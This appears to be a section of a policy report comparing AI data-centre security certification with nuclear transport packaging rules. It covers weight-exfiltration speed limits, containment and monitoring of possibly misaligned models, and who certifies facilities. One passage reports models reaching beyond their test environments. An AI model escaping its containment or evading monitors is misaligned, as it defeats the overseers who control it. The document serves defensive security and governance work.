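A developer needs less evidence to put a model in a broad class than to give it a number. The transport rules also sort packages into broad classes, so even a large error in A2 may not change a package's class. For solids, the Type A limit is a thousand times the excepted limit. A load of 0.1 A2 would still belong in a Type A package if the true A2 were five times higher or lower.

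Nobody knows whether the classes for AI are wide enough to absorb errors in capability evaluations. These errors are most dangerous near a boundary, where a small one changes the safeguards. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes keeping CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines but adding warning levels between them, based on how far a model removes particular bottlenecks in making a weapon. This would make the intermediate safeguards for recent models less improvised. But evaluators already struggle to make coarse distinctions and would have to make finer ones, so one or two warning levels are more realistic than a continuous scale.

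The available evidence could support a modest system in which regulators use compute to decide which models need testing, then give each tested model a separate class for each hazard, such as biology or cyberattacks. If the tests could not rule out the next class up, the developer would have to use the safeguards for that higher class. Further training, or a new way of combining agents, would require a new assessment.

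Classes of this kind would not allow the arithmetic that A2 does, so an operator could not add up the classes of ten models to find the tier for the data centre that holds them. The operator could start with the highest class among them, as US agencies do with datasets, but would then have to check whether the models could do more together than any could alone.

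## Whether AI containment can be tested before the model is known

A laboratory can drop-test a cask before anyone loads it, because the IAEA has fixed the height, the target and the permitted leak, and a dummy load can stand in for the real one. Inspectors could test an AI data centre's protection against theft of a model's weights in much the same way. The filters that limit what users can obtain, and the restrictions on what the model itself can do, would be harder to test in advance because their effectiveness depends more on the model.

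| Function | What inspectors can check without the model | What depends on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the weights from theft | Building, staff vetting, chips, network isolation, limits on outgoing data | Size of the weights; how much an attacker would spend to get them |
| Limiting what users can obtain | Identity checks, access rules, record-keeping, procedures for closing accounts | Which subjects to block; how many dangerous answers get past the filters |
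| Limiting what the model can do | Separate machines, restricted permissions, human approval for important actions | Whether the model can find a gap; whether monitoring would notice |

### A drop test for stolen weights

In March 2026, the SL5 Task Force published a draft standard for the highest of RAND's security levels. The draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), describes a network with no outside connections. The model's weights stay in "weight enclaves", isolated sections that run only tested and digitally signed software. The surrounding rooms have shielding against radio signals and interlocking doors that stop one person from following another inside. At least two people with the highest clearance must be present at all times. An inspector could check nearly all of these measures before any model is installed.

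The part of the draft most like a drop test is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave an enclave, similar to the one RAND suggested. The limit should hold even if an attacker gets past every other defence. Thiergart and colleagues also include regular attempts to smuggle data out, but let each organization decide how often to make them. A standard test, modelled on the IAEA's, might work like this:

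1. The operator fills an enclave with random numbers that take up as much space as a large model.
2. Testers try to copy the file, first from outside, then with a user's access and finally with an employee's.
3. The enclave passes if less than a set share of the file gets out in a set time and the alarms detect the attempt.

The speed limit itself comes from a simple division:

maximum outgoing rate = size of the smallest useful copy / shortest acceptable copying time

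If the smallest useful copy of the model is 2 terabytes and copying it must take at least a year, the transfer limit is about 63 kilobytes per second. The calculation has to use the smallest useful copy because a thief might compress the weights first. If the limit were based on the uncompressed size, compressing the weights to a quarter of that size would cut the copying time from a year to three months.

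As with RAND's limit, a smaller model could get out sooner. A certificate for the enclave would therefore need a minimum size for its contents, whereas a Type B certificate sets maximums. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their limit depends on the weights being much larger than the outputs that have to leave the enclave, and they call for other controls when that does not hold. The limit also does little to stop a rival from collecting a model's answers and using them to train an imitation.

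### Why filters and monitoring need the model

Some limits on users depend little on the model. For example, Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic merged two programmes for its bug-finding models into three access tiers. An inspector could check how a company vets applicants for each tier without seeing the model.

Testers could try a fixed set of dangerous requests on a filter that reads only users' questions. But a filter that reads answers has to recognize dangerous information however the model writes it, and a new model might present the same information in a form the filter has never processed. Testers also need to know how often the filter blocks harmless work, since a filter that blocked everything would pass any safety test.

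Similarly, only some restrictions on the model's own actions can be tested before the model is known. An inspector can confirm that a machine has no network connection without knowing which model will run on it, but testing a monitoring system that looks for unusual behaviour requires knowing what is usual for that model. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model as a kind of insider threat and expect many defences against spies to work against it too. They leave measures designed specifically for misaligned AI to later versions, so even this very demanding draft mainly covers theft and sabotage by people.

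### The case for building early

Secure buildings and chips take years to develop, while leading companies release new models every few months. A developer that waited for a dangerous model before starting construction would be too late. The SL5 Task Force wants companies to be able to reach the highest security level by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to develop the hardware, software, staff vetting and buildings.

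A more limited kind of facility may be possible sooner. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes sites that only run trained models, using one-way data links and mathematical proofs that critical components behave as designed. The researchers think operators could build these sites now with proven technology. But fixed software and limited connections would make them unsuitable for most commercial work, so the researchers recommend them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

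Early certification would also need a shared standard. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) found that the most widely used security standards were not designed for AI training. They assume that operators can inspect traffic entering and leaving a site, but huge amounts of data move between chips in a training cluster, and there may be nowhere to inspect it. Without a suitable standard, operators have to improvise, and outsiders cannot assess the results consistently.

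*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends a security standard that starts with current best practice and adds stronger levels in phases. Governments could then use the standard in purchasing and export rules, and companies could use it to show insurers and customers how secure they are.

The US government has begun this work. In July 2026, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) published *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft for NIST and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both part of the Commerce Department. The draft is meant to prepare for security guidelines and covers only the computing environment. A parallel project will cover buildings, staff and suppliers. The agenda for a NIST workshop held the same month (NIST, 2026) also lists talks on the SL5 standard, a RAND standard for SL3 and a CAISI framework.

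### Renting certified space

A small developer could rent space in a certified facility instead of building one. This has precedents outside AI. In December 2025, the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced that it had earned a US military cybersecurity certification, which lets it host controlled data for researchers and companies (SDSC, 2025).

Federal agencies already use some AI models through approved cloud services. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) point out that this arrangement lets developers serve agencies without applying the full set of security controls to their own systems. A certified facility protects only the copy of a model inside it, so if a company trains a model on ordinary servers and then moves it to a certified site, a thief can still target any copy left behind.

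Developers also save checkpoints regularly during training so they can resume after a fault. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that each checkpoint is a portable copy of the model. Renting would therefore work best if the developer also trained the model at the certified site or could show that it had deleted every other copy.

### Attackers improve, but a 9 m drop never gets harder

Security ratings become outdated sooner than Type B certificates because attackers improve, and the 2026 figures show how quickly their tools can change. The table combines counts of recorded software flaws from Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*; monthly and exploitation figures that Greig (2026), in *Google*, attributes to Google's threat researchers; and benchmark results from Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

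| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws recorded | 48,150 in all of 2025 | 97,664 in 2026, by 14 November |
| Flaws recorded per month | 5,045 in January 2026 | 10,740 in August 2026 |
| Flaws exploited, by Google's count | 127 in all of 2025 | 141 in the first eight months of 2026 |
| Share of flaws AI models found on the CyberGym benchmark | Under 20% at the start of 2025 | Over 85% in 2026 |

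Much of the rise in recorded flaws comes from researchers using AI to search for them, so it does not mean that attacks have doubled. The security firm VulnCheck estimates that attackers still exploit only about 1.4% of all recorded flaws. Poireault (2026) reports in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* that the share was about 1% in July for flaws discovered by AI. But because the total has doubled, a steady share still means twice as many exploited flaws. Google's narrower count also rose, from about 11 a month in 2025 to 18 a month in 2026.

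Defenders can use the same AI tools, but fixing flaws takes longer than finding them. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings to its public ledger between September and early November but recorded only 15 more fixes. Many of these findings may be false alarms or duplicates. As of October, Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible flaws and had been able to check only about 6,000 by hand.

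These figures cover all kinds of software, and a weight enclave that runs very few programs would be exposed to few of the flaws. The figures are still a strong argument against permanent certificates. They also weaken ratings based on an attacker's budget, as RAND's levels partly are, because AI could let a small criminal group do what once took a much larger one. Nevo expects AI models to make attackers with fewer resources increasingly capable.

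The obvious remedy is an expiry date. In one proposal, Mitch and colleagues suggest that an authorization could last two years, with regular scans during that period and a new assessment after any major change to the model. Two years may be too long for software. A certificate issued in January 2025 would still be valid in December 2026, although in that time AI models improved from under 20% to over 85% on CyberGym.

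Certification could expire at different times for different parts of a facility. Walls, radio shielding and a hardware limit on outgoing data change slowly, so an inspector might recheck them every few years. Software would need testing much more often, using the best attack tools available at the time, including AI, so each retest would be harder than the last.

A facility could then fail a test with a valuable model inside. The IAEA can let older package designs stay in use for years because crashes don't become more violent in the meantime, but a long transition for a vulnerable data centre would give attackers time to use what the testers had found. The operator would therefore need a plan to disconnect the model or move it to another certified site.

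### Contents that act on their container

Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all reported tests in which models reached beyond their test environments (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A certificate based only on human attackers would not cover this danger.

Radioactive contents can also damage their containers, which is one reason a Type B certificate lists the contents allowed inside. An AI certificate could similarly list the models or class of models allowed in a facility. To test the facility, inspectors could have a highly capable model look for weaknesses, then approve the facility only for models that are no more capable.

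An AI version would be less reliable than the nuclear one, because capability evaluations don't put an upper limit on what a model can do. Its list would also go out of date with almost every new generation of models.

Approval would therefore work better in two stages. An inspector would certify the building, chips, network and staff in advance, and a reviewer would later decide whether a particular model could go inside. Federal agencies already do something similar when they authorize their own use of a certified cloud service. The second review would have to be much faster than the NRC's 14-month review of a new drum for the TRUPACT-II, or developers would have a strong incentive to avoid it.

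### A theft that nobody can reverse

Searchers recovered the caesium capsule lost in Western Australia within days. Nobody can be as confident of recovering stolen weights, because the thief can make any number of copies and hide them anywhere.

The best reply is to slow the theft enough that staff have time to stop it. If copying the whole model would take a year, a thief would have about 2% of the file after a week, which is probably useless. The test should therefore cover both the speed limit and the time staff take to notice a leak and cut the connection.

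This would not protect against someone carrying a disk out. Thiergart and colleagues require operators to use encrypted physical media for transfers above the speed limit, so those disks and their encryption keys would need separate security tests.

### A useful model has to communicate

The speed limit also restricts how many people can use the model. At about six bytes per word, 63 kilobytes per second is roughly 10,500 words of plain text per second. If each user received 30 words per second, the enclave could serve about 350 people at once. That might be enough for a research team, but not for a public chatbot with many millions of users.

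Thiergart and colleagues suggest that operators can save some of this capacity by removing a model's intermediate reasoning before its answer leaves the enclave, or by doing more of the work inside. Their main use case is a company close to fully automating AI research, where much of a model's value would come from internal work. The strictest tier therefore makes most sense before a model's public release. To release the model widely, the developer would have to accept weaker protection against theft or show that the model no longer needed the strictest tier.

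The limit could also interfere with training if developers want to train one model across several sites. Under the draft, enclaves at different sites cannot have a direct network connection, and any transfer too large for the speed limit would have to go on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues say this might make some distributed training infeasible and list it as an open question.

### Software that changes after certification

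A steel cask changes little between inspections, but engineers may update the software in a data centre every week. The SL5 draft keeps unapproved software out of the weight enclaves and allows more freedom elsewhere on the network. An authority could set similar rules for recertification, requiring the operator only to record small changes but to run a new test when the enclave's boundary changes.

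AI chips could make this easier to enforce. The draft requires them to provide cryptographic proof of their identity and configuration, a process called remote attestation. An inspector could then check between visits whether a chip was still running the approved firmware.

Current chips are not good enough for this to replace inspections. Thiergart and colleagues note that on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checks depend on the computer's main processor. Commercial security designs also generally don't protect against physical attacks. Better chips would take years to develop, which is another reason to agree on requirements early.

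### Who would issue the certificate

Under the SL5 draft, the site's own chief security officer or security manager approves the facility. This is quick, and the person knows the site well, but the company would be judging a building it wants to use. Type A packages are also self-certified, but an SL5 site would hold the models that would do the most damage if stolen.

Outside auditors would add some independence. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for four layers of protection: internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor and oversight by independent board members. The accord is voluntary, and Mascellino reports that Trump called it morally binding. The companies agreed on dates in December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

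| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The auditors may therefore start work a month before the standards are due, and they have no deadline for finishing an audit. Because the standards are internal, an auditor could confirm that a company follows its own rules without showing that those rules are strict enough or comparable with another company's. The accord could still help prepare for certification by giving auditors experience inside the companies.

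Mitch and colleagues compare three more formal schemes with self-regulation:

| Scheme | Expected security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory government standards | High | High | High |
| Authorization for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry consortium | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | None |

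The mandatory scheme comes closest to having a competent authority. A regulator could inspect companies, order them to fix critical failures within 30 days and suspend their operations. Government hackers from agencies such as the National Security Agency could test the most powerful developers' defences. Their involvement matters for the highest tier because private auditors are unlikely to know all the methods that foreign intelligence services use.

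The scheme would sort models by training compute, which is an unreliable guide to how dangerous they are. The federal authorization scheme would instead set the security level by how sensitive the government's data and decisions are, so a model that could help design weapons might need only basic protection if an agency used it for personnel records.

Each of the three schemes starts with a developer and its model or intended use, so none would certify an empty facility. A regulator could still adapt the same inspections and penetration tests for a data centre that had no model yet.

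The US government already has a role in reviewing the contents, which here are the AI models. A June 2026 executive order provides for a 30-day government review of powerful models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. A mandatory certificate for the facilities that hold these models would be a larger step. Mitch and colleagues' version would need new legislation from Congress, and Trump said when he signed the accord that AI companies should police themselves.
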